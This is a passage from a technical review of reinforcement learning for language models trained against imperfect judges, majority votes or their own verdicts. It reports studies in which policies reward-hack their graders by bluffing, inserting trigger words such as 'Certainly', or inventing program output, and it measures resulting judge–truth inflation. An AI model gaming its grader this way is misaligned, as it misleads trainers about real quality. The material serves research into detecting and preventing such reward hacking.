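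If the judge approves all eight answers, including the six wrong ones, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing more from this problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the grader is correct. Eight approvals from a correct grader mean that the policy has mastered the problem, but a lenient judge gives the same rewards on a problem that the policy mostly gets wrong.

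### Shares over many updates

Suppose that 20% of the policy's answers are right and approved, 30% are wrong but approved, and 50% are wrong and rejected, and that each update doubles the weight of approved answers relative to rejected ones. The first update changes the proportions from 20 : 30 : 50 to 40 : 60 : 50, which are 26.7%, 40% and 33.3% of the new total of 150.

| Updates | Right (accuracy) | Wrong but approved | Wrong and rejected | Pass rate | False-positive rate |
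|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 40% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 32% | 48% | 20% | 80% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 11.1% | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| Limit | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling is too fast for a single real update, but the multiplication itself follows from a standard result. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply it to training without labels. If a penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the policy from moving away from its current version, the best new policy is

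$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards of 1 and 0, every approved answer gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, over every rejected one. A factor of two corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.44. An actual training step moves only part of the way towards this policy.

In the example, the same updates double both accuracy, from 20% to 40%, and the judge–truth gap, from 30 points to 60. A trainer who checks accuracy partway through will see real progress, but must compare it with the reward to see the inflation.

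Because right answers and wrongly approved ones grow by the same factor, their ratio stays at 2 : 3. The final accuracy is therefore the share of the judge's initial approvals that were deserved:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f} = \frac{0.20}{0.50} = 40\%$$

Here $a$, $t$ and $f$ are the initial accuracy, true-positive rate and false-positive rate. This limit is above the initial accuracy whenever $t > f$. The false-positive rate still climbs to 100%, even though the judge would grade any given answer the same way at the end of training as at the start.

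The calculation assumes that the judge treats the same kind of wrong answer the same way every time. This is realistic for test suites because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once will pass it on every attempt.

If the judge instead approved each wrong answer at random, with a probability of 37.5%, the initial pass rate would still be 50%. But no kind of wrong answer would be approved consistently, so all of them would lose ground to the right answers and accuracy would approach 100%. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this result for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. With random errors, accuracy rises if the judge is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, stays the same if both are equally likely to be approved, and falls if a wrong answer is more likely to be approved. They found the same turning point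 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. The same initial false-positive rate of 37.5% could therefore lead to a final accuracy of 40% or near 100%, depending on whether the mistakes repeat.

### When accuracy falls

Accuracy never declines in the shares example, so the example cannot explain the runs in which policies got worse. Explaining those runs requires the further assumption that the changes that increase approval also make right answers rarer.

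The example lets training adjust each share separately, but in practice training can only make a policy more likely to answer in a certain way, and each way of answering produces its own mixture of right and wrong results. Suppose careful work gives a right answer 60% of the time, and the judge approves it only when it is right. Bluffing never gives a right answer, but the judge always approves it. Careful work then earns an average reward of 0.6 and bluffing earns 1, so training replaces careful work with bluffing and accuracy falls to zero.

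This judge might do well in an initial audit. If the policy bluffs only 10% of the time at first, the judge approves every right answer and about 22% of wrong ones. Having $t$ above $f$ protects accuracy from random errors, but not from a bluff the policy can learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting flaws in an otherwise correct grader. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One flawed grader accepted wrong totals close to the correct one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below that of a run with a correct grader. The policy had learned approximate arithmetic, a useful skill, but exact totals earned no more reward than close ones.

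Two other graders accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it before mostly genuine working, and accuracy again levelled off. When the word was "python", the policy began to imitate Python code and invent the program's output instead of doing the calculation. For the sum above, whose total is 79.637, it gave about −33.05. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct grader.

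Accuracy can also fall because GRPO favours answers that are already common. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a penalty for leaving the current policy keeps the ratio between equally rewarded answers constant, as in the shares example. Without the penalty, the more common of two approved answers grows faster. If the 30% of answers that are wrongly approved all make the same mistake, that mistake grows faster than the right answer. Accuracy still rises at first, as both replace rejected answers, but it peaks below 30% and then falls.

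If the 30% instead consists of ten different mistakes at 3% each, the right answer is the most common approved answer and eventually dominates. This result extends equations that Rad and colleagues used for random errors. It assumes that each answer can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a neural network. The result suggests that the variety of a judge's mistakes matters, as well as how often it makes them.

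### When the reward is agreement

Majority-vote training rewards every answer that matches the policy's most common one. No judge reads the reasoning or grades the answer, so the updates can differ sharply from those a judge would produce.

Suppose the starting shares are the same, but the 30% of answers that were wrong but approved all give the same number, and the other 50% are scattered over many numbers. The vote rewards only the 30%. If an update doubles their weight, the share of right answers falls from 20% to 15.4%, while the share of the popular wrong answer rises to 46.2%. A judge that approved both the right answers and the popular wrong one would have raised accuracy to 26.7%. On this problem the vote is worse than a random judge, since it rejects every right answer and approves some wrong ones. The vote makes no mistakes on problems where the right answer is the most popular.

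Voting can therefore work very well if the policy's most common answers are usually right. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points over the untrained models across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed such training for longer. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in maths, and took a vote among 32 answers to each problem. On two of their three training sets, the policy did about as well on unseen competition problems as one trained on true labels. Its peak accuracy was roughly double that of the starting model.

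The third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition training site. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels, but it peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed as the reward jumped towards its maximum. After 1,200 steps, the policy answered every prompt with incoherent text and a boxed answer of 1. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began before the policy had gone through the data once, and memorizing answers to repeated problems cannot have caused it.

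A policy that gives the same answer to every problem gets the full reward, because every vote is unanimous. It gains the most from this on hard problems, where its answers would otherwise tend to disagree. If the most common answer gets 30% of the votes, the average reward is 0.3, and always giving the same answer raises it to 1. If the most common answer already gets 90%, the reward can rise by only 0.1. This fits two of Shafayat and colleagues' other results. Training on an easier set of problems took more than two passes through the data to collapse, and training on the easiest third of DAPO did not collapse in three passes.

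They also computed the majority-vote labels once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed. Training was then stable and reached similar accuracy. Under fixed labels, a stock answer of 1 gets no reward unless it was already the majority answer, so the collapse depended on labels that changed with the policy. Freezing a judge's weights does not give the same protection, because the judge still grades whatever new text the policy writes.

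### Sharpening what the model already believes

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the failures of such training as sharpening, in which the policy becomes more certain of what it already believed. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer to a problem. With the reward fixed, the best new policy gives it with probability

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

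which is larger than $p$. If the majority answer never changes, repeated updates drive $p$ to 1. The policy ends up always giving the answer that was most popular at the start, whether or not it is right.

The best numerical illustration comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on synthetic arithmetic. The table compares the share of single attempts that were correct with the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

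| Training | Single attempts right | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| True labels | 93.2% | 95.5% |

After training on voted labels, the two figures are nearly equal, so the policy gets most problems either right every time or wrong every time. Its average improved, but it could no longer reach a right answer on 29% of the problems. Training on true labels made the policy reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally, which training on voted labels often cannot do.

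In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during voting-based training of three models. Of these problems, 44.5% were already solvable and stayed that way. Only 0.7% counted as newly learned, while 21.6% got worse and rarely recovered. With Llama-3.2-3B, 53.8% of the problems in one benchmark got worse, yet the model's average accuracy on it rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because gains on other problems outweighed the losses. With Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of that benchmark reliably before training, only 0.8% got worse.

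Sharpening explains why wrong answers become fixed on individual problems, but it does not by itself predict the stock answer that Shafayat and colleagues observed. In the mathematical result, each problem keeps its own majority answer. A policy that answers 1 to everything no longer gives most of those majority answers, so something it learned on some problems must have changed its answers to the others.

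Experiments by He and colleagues on training set size support this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps with majority-vote rewards on problems sampled from the DAPO dataset. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a small set leads the policy to memorize particular answers, whereas a large one pushes it towards a general habit. The policy also moved about twice as far from the starting model with 512 problems as with 32.

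They also chose 32 problems for which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. The model may have become more confident on problems where it already favored the right answer, as He and colleagues believe. But the model belongs to the Qwen family, and researchers have raised the scores of some Qwen models with random rewards, so the content of the labels may have mattered little.

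The form of the collapse depends on how the reward measures confidence. He et al. also tried rewards based on the probabilities the policy gave to its own words, without a vote. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting than with either of these rewards.

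He et al. conclude that training always collapses eventually. Even with the most stable settings they found after extensive tuning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The starting model made a large difference. A Llama base model failed by step 40 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by about step 200, but a version of the Qwen model trained on a DeepSeek model's reasoning was still stable when its run ended. The evidence for eventual collapse is therefore good for small base models trained on large, varied datasets, but weaker for models that begin with mostly right answers.

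### Measuring the loop

Tan and colleagues call the process a self-confirming loop, and they introduce three measures to find which part does the most harm. Here $r_i$ is the reward that answer $i$ receives, and $r_i^*$ is the reward it would receive if it were graded against an answer key.

Reward noise is the average size of the error, $|r_i - r_i^*|$. In the group of eight answers at the start of this section, three rewards are wrong by 1, so the noise is 0.375.

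Coupling is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward the policy would have given itself from its own answers alone. It is always 1 when the policy is the only source of the reward, so it is informative only when another source contributes.

Skew is the total under-reward divided by the total over-reward, minus the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is the value that random errors would produce. A negative skew means that the errors lean towards over-reward. The group of eight has no under-reward, so its skew is $0 - 2/6$, or about −0.33.

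Tan and colleagues started with correct rewards for the arithmetic problems and corrupted them in controlled ways, separately varying the amount of noise, the share of errors that were over-rewards, and the strength of the coupling. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, accuracy was lower when more of the errors were over-rewards. Stronger coupling helped on problems where the policy's majority answer was right and hurt where it was wrong.

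The group of eight suggests why over-reward is worse. Unlike a wrong rejection, a wrong approval encourages a mistake and reduces the advantage of every right answer in the group. Over-reward was also worse in other experiments, though the differences were small. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with correct rewards. Rejecting 10% of right answers at random lowered this to 47.8%, and approving 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8%.

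Tan and colleagues also repaired the errors of a majority-vote reward during training, using the answer key:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of wrong approvals | 66.6% |
| 30% of wrong approvals | 75.4% |
| 50% of wrong approvals | 83.1% |
| All wrong approvals | 96.0% |
| All wrong rejections | 74.8% |

They take this as evidence that wrong approvals are the main obstacle. That is true of voting, but the comparison doesn't show that each wrong approval does more harm than each wrong rejection. When a vote picks a wrong answer, that answer must be at least as common as the right one, so there are at least as many wrong approvals as wrong rejections. The experiment with constant noise is better evidence about how much harm each kind of error does.

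In the setup that produced the 96.0% result, every wrong approval is removed, so when the majority answer to a problem is wrong, all answers to it get a reward of zero. The policy then learns nothing from that problem until the right answer wins the vote. Skipping those problems was enough to reach about the same accuracy as training on true labels. This suggests that voting fails mainly because it trains on problems where the policy's most common answer is wrong, not because it lacks labels for them.

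### Voting with more than one policy

Without an answer key, a trainer can't identify those problems directly. Tan and colleagues train several policies and pool their votes, so that the other policies can outvote a mistake that one policy makes often. Suppose the first policy gives the same wrong answer five times out of eight and the right one twice. Voting alone, it would reward the wrong answer. If a second policy gives the right answer six times and that wrong answer once, the right answer wins the pooled vote by eight to six.

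The method also softens the reward when the vote is close. With $s$ as an answer's share of the pooled votes, the reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{matches the majority}]$$

where $\alpha$ rises with the policies' combined confidence. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 in the example, the right answer would earn 0.75 and the mistake about 0.19. When the majority is uncertain, the program also trains on fewer of the answers that match it. At the end, it merges the policies' weights into a single model.

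Tan and colleagues compared the method with others on competition maths and arithmetic. For competition maths, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. The arithmetic results are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the reward | Competition maths | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 48.3% |
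| Majority vote, one policy | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Best other label-free method | 35.3% | 60.4% |
| Pooled vote, two policies | 37.5% | 69.2% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 93.2% |

The method's reported 6.2% gain over the best label-free alternative and 3.6% shortfall from true labels are relative figures from the competition column, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 points. On arithmetic, the pooled vote beat the alternatives by a wider margin but remained 24 points below true labels, and using four policies raised its score only to 71.5%. The shortfall is probably larger there because the arithmetic model learned much more from true labels. The arithmetic gains seem to depend on the content of the reward, since random rewards produced no improvement.

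Most of the benefit came from pooling. With four policies, a plain pooled vote scored 67.6% on arithmetic, and the other refinements added about four points. But pooling cannot remove a mistake that all the policies tend to make, and these policies all started as copies of one model and differed only because they trained on different problems and sampled different answers. On competition maths, the pooled vote was at most about five points more accurate than the average policy, and this advantage shrank to two points by the end of training.

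Rewarding the model with its own verdicts gave the worst result on competition maths, leaving the policy well below its starting point, although the same kind of reward helped on arithmetic. He and colleagues had more success with verdicts on Countdown, the number puzzle. Around step 200, their policy began to exploit its judge and the reward became less accurate, but its accuracy then recovered and the policy kept improving. A confidence-based reward did much worse on the same task. However, their base model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts they tried. He and colleagues class these verdicts as an external reward because checking a sum is easier than finding one. That reason applies better to a program that does the arithmetic than to a language model asked for its opinion.

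## When the pass rate parts from real quality

A pass rate can rise without the answers improving, either because the judge becomes more lenient or because the policy learns to exploit mistakes the judge already makes. Freezing the judge prevents only the first, so the remedy depends on which is happening.

### Old and new judges, old and new answers

To separate the two effects, a researcher can save the judge and a batch of wrong answers at the start of training, do the same at the end, and have each judge grade each batch. Outside labels identify which answers are wrong. The false-positive rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

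| | Old wrong answers | New wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 30% | 45% |
| New judge | 60% | 80% |

Tracking only the live judge on current answers would show a rise from 30% to 80%. The old judge approves 45% of the new answers, so more persuasive answers alone account for 15 points. The new judge approves 60% of the old answers, so a looser judge alone accounts for 30. The remaining 5 points appear only when the new judge grades the new answers, perhaps because the policy has learned tricks that suit its current judge. Writing $F_{ja}$ for the false-positive rate of judge $j$ on answers $a$, with 0 for old and 1 for new:

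$$F_{11}-F_{00} = \underbrace{(F_{01}-F_{00})}_{\text{answers: }15} + \underbrace{(F_{10}-F_{00})}_{\text{judge: }30} + \underbrace{(F_{11}-F_{10}-F_{01}+F_{00})}_{\text{combination: }5}$$

The two batches need to cover the same questions, because an improved policy gets mainly hard questions wrong, and a judge may miss more mistakes on those. Both judges also need to grade some right answers. A judge that approves more of both right and wrong answers has become more lenient, while one that approves more wrong answers and fewer right ones has become worse at telling them apart.

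None of the studies described so far reports all four figures for a language model. Zhou compared old and new answers under the old judge, as did Wang, whose judge never changes. Chen and Pan compared the old and new judge on old images, using pairwise rankings instead of approval rates. Africa and Ting's self-assigned grades and the collapse that Dash and colleagues reported reflect changes in both the answers and the judge. Rentschler and Roberts compared the accuracy of policies trained with live and frozen judges, but didn't re-grade saved answers.

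### Why live judges collapse in some studies

Self-judging with a live judge collapsed in Dash and colleagues' study but worked as well as a frozen judge in Rentschler and Roberts's shorter runs. The difference might come from training the model on its own grades. Africa and Ting trained their model this way and the grades inflated, while Rentschler and Roberts did not use such training. Dash and colleagues' unprotected run can't confirm or refute this explanation, because it is unclear whether that run trained the model on its grades.

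*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared live and frozen judges over a longer period. The researchers, from the Chinese company Ant Group, used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. The judge ruled on each criterion separately, about 11 per conversation, and the reward was the share of available points that the response earned. They trained the model only on the responses, not on the verdicts.

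After about 1,250 steps, GPT-4.1 graded the policies on 1,000 harder questions. The untrained model scored 0.147, the policy trained with a frozen copy of itself as judge scored 0.446, and two policies trained with a live judge scored 0.486 and 0.500. The live judge's agreement with physicians' verdicts did not fall during training. These results fit the explanation based on verdict training, though GPT-4.1 is also a language model and may share some of the judge's mistakes. The responses also became longer and scored worse for clear communication.

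Chen and Pan's image generator shows that a live judge can also deteriorate without training on verdicts, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

Comparing the four studies suggests another explanation:

| Study | With a frozen copy as judge | With a live judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (HealthBench Hard) | 0.147 to 0.446 | 0.147 to 0.486–0.500 |
| Rentschler and Roberts (GSM8K, short runs) | Large gain | Nearly the same gain |
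| Dash and colleagues (IFEval) | 73.9% to 73.8% by step 200 | 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 |
| Chen and Pan (GenEval) | Loss of 7.6 points | Loss of 9.4 points |

Letting the judge change did no harm when the frozen copy gave useful rewards, but the live judge did worse when the frozen copy's rewards were useless or harmful. Because the policy and the judge share weights, whatever the policy learns may carry over into its judging, so good updates would preserve or improve the judge and bad ones would damage it. The comparison covers only four studies, with different models, tasks and run lengths, and no one has tested this explanation directly.

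The labels used to update a judge also matter. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied self-driving policies instead of language models. After each policy change, the researchers updated a critic that decided whether to keep the new version, and compared its assessments with those of a separate, sealed judge. After the first update, the gap between critic and judge was 0.095 for a critic trained on its own labels and 0.045 for one trained on true labels. In every run, the critic trained on its own labels kept a policy that drove worse in Boston than the one it replaced.

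*J-Zero* (2026) reports that a judge updated alongside a language-model policy improved from 92.6% to 94.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs. However, a judge can improve at ranking fixed pairs while approving more of its own policy's mistakes.

### A better judge or a bigger lead over the policy

If the underlying problem is a poor judge, a better one should help. A judge could be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it could be further ahead of the policy in ability. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy exploited its judge sooner when they restricted the judge's reasoning. That result is consistent with either kind of improvement helping, because the restriction made the judge less accurate and also reduced its lead over the policy.

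Wang's October 2026 study tried to separate them by pairing policies and judges of different sizes. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight frozen judges came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2 families. Wang then trained each policy with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150–250 steps, with 64 answers per step and two to four runs per pairing. The judge read a problem and a solution, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" as its next word.

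Wang measured each judge's initial ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each pairing, Wang set the approval threshold so that 80% of right answers passed before training, then measured how far the false-positive rate rose towards 100%:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

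Here $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false positive rate before training. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from about 27% to 86%, so $h$ was about 0.8. The table gives the average $h$ over steps 101–150.

| Judge (parameters) | AUC, 0.5B policy | $h$, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | $h$, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
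| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.84 | 0.67 | – | – |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 0.76 | 0.99 | – | – |
| OLMo-2 (7B) | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | – | – | 0.70 | 0.98 |

In two comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was easier to exploit, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that lead were what mattered. The 3B Qwen2.5 judge had about six times as many parameters as its 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge had about five times as many as its 1.5B policy. But $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge, and it ended much higher with the 3B judge. In the second comparison, the 0.5B policy exploited the 1.5B judge sooner and more thoroughly than the 1.5B policy exploited the 3B judge, although the 1.5B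 judge had the larger lead. Wang had chosen both comparisons before running the 3B judge.

Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between final $h$ and the judge's AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the judge's lead, which Wang calculated from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. This suggests that AUC is the better predictor, but 12 pairings are too few to show it. Many of the pairings also share a judge or a policy, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

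The study also did not test a judge clearly weaker than the policy. The 0.6B Qwen3 judge was smaller than the policy but solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). The policy exploited this judge no sooner than it exploited the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, which had a similar AUC.

Parameter count was a useful guide only within a model family. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, $h$ ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2.5 to 0.85 for OLMo-2. This may explain why larger self-judging models showed no less inflation in Zhou's experiment. On the same set of answers, Zhou's 4B judge approved right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the gap for the 14B judge was only 38 points.

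A strict judge isn't necessarily good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Before training, the starting version of Zhou's 8B model approved only 44% of its own policy's wrong answers, a smaller share than the 4B or 14B version did. After training, it approved 93%, a larger share than either.

### Checks on the judge study

Wang also tested whether a measurement made before training could predict how badly a judge would fail. Across the first eight pairings, the best of eight candidate measurements was the slope relating a judge's score to the probability that an answer was right. Its rank correlation with final $h$ was 0.95 in magnitude, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and trained the smaller policy against three new judges. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and its predictions of final $h$ were off by an average of 0.19.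 AUC ordered all three pairs correctly, with an average error of about 0.10. A random predictor would order three judges correctly one time in six, so this test does not establish that AUC is reliable.

Errors in extracting final answers could also have created false positives. Wang's program first required a number after the marker "####", but some policies stopped writing the marker during training, so the program marked their right answers wrong. Wang switched to a looser rule that took the last number in the solution if the marker was missing. To test that rule, Wang and an AI agent read 300 answers that the judge had approved and the program had marked wrong. The program was mistaken about 17 of them (5.7%). Twelve came from the 1.5B policy paired with the 7B judge, and a corrected rule lowered that pairing's $h$ from 0.41 to 0.37. No other pairing's $h$ changed by more than 0.01, so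 parsing errors do not explain the main result.

Accuracy depended on how Wang sampled the answers. During training, the policy chose words partly at random, and the accuracy of these answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. By step 50, the 1.5B policy trained with the 3B judge had gained 23 points on held-out problems when sampled this way, but only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most likely next word. Most of the rise was therefore sharpening, in which the policy puts more probability on answers it already favors. The same thing happened early in training when Wang used true answers as the reward, so sharpening is not a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge. But a trainer who checked only randomly sampled answers would see accuracy improve while the judge approved more and more of the wrong ones.

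### Whether a calibrated judge stays reliable

AUC measures how well a judge ranks answers. Calibration measures whether its scores match how often the answers are right. Among the answers that a well-calibrated judge scores at 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into ten groups by score:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average score}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

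where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from November 2026, measured this error on the policy's own answers throughout training. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on 5,584 competition maths problems. Its judge was a separate model with 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that gave the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers asked the judge each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to remove any bias towards the first or second option. They then adjusted the probability $p$ with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

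$$r = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

The function $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ is its inverse, so the result is again between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the judge, $a$ and $b$.

Over 100 steps, the policy wrote 25,600 answers. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same model but took its probability directly from next-word prediction. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy and did not drift upwards. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%, so most of the gain depended on what the judge rewarded.

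The outside labels and the frozen judge don't explain why the policy failed to exploit the judge. The labels tied the judge's scores to the truth at the start, and freezing the judge kept later updates from changing its standard. But Wang also froze the judges and rescaled their scores with two numbers fitted on answers from before training, and the policies still learned to exploit them. Rescaling also never changes which of two answers scores higher when $a$ is positive, so it can't correct a judge that scores a persuasive wrong answer above a right one.

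The judge's ability and the short training run are more likely explanations. The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and its AUC on the policy's answers was 0.956, well above that of any of Wang's judges. The judge without the special output layer also had a high AUC, 0.943, and showed no growing inflation, with an average reward that stayed 9 to 13 points below the truth. In these runs, then, good calibration did not determine whether a judge resisted exploitation.

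The judge was less reliable on hard problems. The researchers restarted from the original policy and trained it for 50 steps on 1,758 problems it usually failed. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The judge–truth gap had changed from negative to positive because the problems were harder. Yet the judge approved about 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so the policy had not learned to exploit it. Accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for training on the answer key.

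Longer training can make even a frozen judge unreliable. As Chen and Pan's image policy moved away from its starting point, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then tried updating the judge on its own labels after every 2,000 steps. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. A hundred steps may be too few to reveal a similar decline in the maths judge.

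### Starting accuracy

A policy that gives many wrong answers leaves more room for inflation. Zhou trained the same 4B model in three settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before | Largest possible gap | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems), with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

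Much of the difference in the final gap is therefore arithmetic, but the false-positive rate also ended lower in the second setting, at 54% compared with 91% in the first. The comparison is only partly controlled because Zhou changed the questions as well as the answer format and ran the second setting only once.

Wang's pairings are a better test of whether low accuracy makes each wrong answer more likely to pass, because policies with different starting accuracies trained against the same judge. The weaker policy ended with the higher $h$ under the 3B Qwen2.5 judge, but the two policies ended level under the 7B judge once Wang had corrected the parsing errors. The evidence that low accuracy makes each wrong answer more likely to pass is therefore weak, although low accuracy clearly gives a judge more wrong answers to approve.

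### Vague criteria

The best controlled evidence on vague criteria is still Simonds and colleagues' Countdown experiment, in which only the most explicit judge prompt resisted exploitation.

Dash and colleagues varied the source of the checklist while keeping the judge and the training method the same. After 200 steps, the policies scored as follows on IFEval:

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
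|---|---|---|
| The starting policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true constraints | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Better checklists led to better policies, and the stronger judge partly made up for poor checklists. This shows that criteria affect quality, but not that vague criteria cause inflation. A bad checklist may omit a requirement, and even a perfect judge would then reward the wrong behaviour.

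Splitting a task into separate requirements also did less to prevent wrong approvals than to stop the judges from rejecting good work. When the 20B judge ruled on a whole response, it approved 48% of fully correct ones. When it ruled on one requirement at a time, it approved 87% of the requirements that the response met. Its rate of wrong approvals fell only from 34% to 28%, and the 120B judge's rate stayed at 29%.

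Physician-written criteria may have helped Ye and colleagues' live judge succeed where Dash and colleagues' failed. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because Ye and colleagues also used a much larger model, which could reason before each verdict.

### Length of training

Evidence about the effect of training length comes mostly from within single runs, where the task and method stay the same. Accuracy fell late in Rentschler and Roberts's long run and in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which is good evidence that a procedure can be safe for a while and then fail.

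These runs don't establish how many training steps are safe. Wang's policies fooled some judges within 20 steps, while Ye and colleagues' policy was still improving after more than 700. The studies also used different numbers of answers per step, with 64 in Wang's, 128 in Ye and colleagues' and 256 in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

A better measure is how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Wang estimated this distance by taking the trained policy's answers and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under the trained policy and under the starting policy. The 0.5B policy reached an $h$ of 0.3 against the 3B judge at a distance of 5 to 7, meaning its answers had become roughly 150 to 1,500 times more likely. The 1.5B policy reached the same level against the 7B judge at a distance of 14 to 16, in the two runs where Wang measured it. So even by this measure,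 some judges fail much sooner than others.

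## Ways to prevent the inflation and the outside labels they need

Stopping training early keeps the policy from changing enough to exploit the judge's errors, but it also prevents any further learning. The alternative is to keep the judge accurate as the policy changes, usually by training the judge too. This requires correct labels, and trainers use self-judging because those are scarce. Most proposed remedies are therefore designed to need few labels.

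### Soft-SVeRL's safeguards

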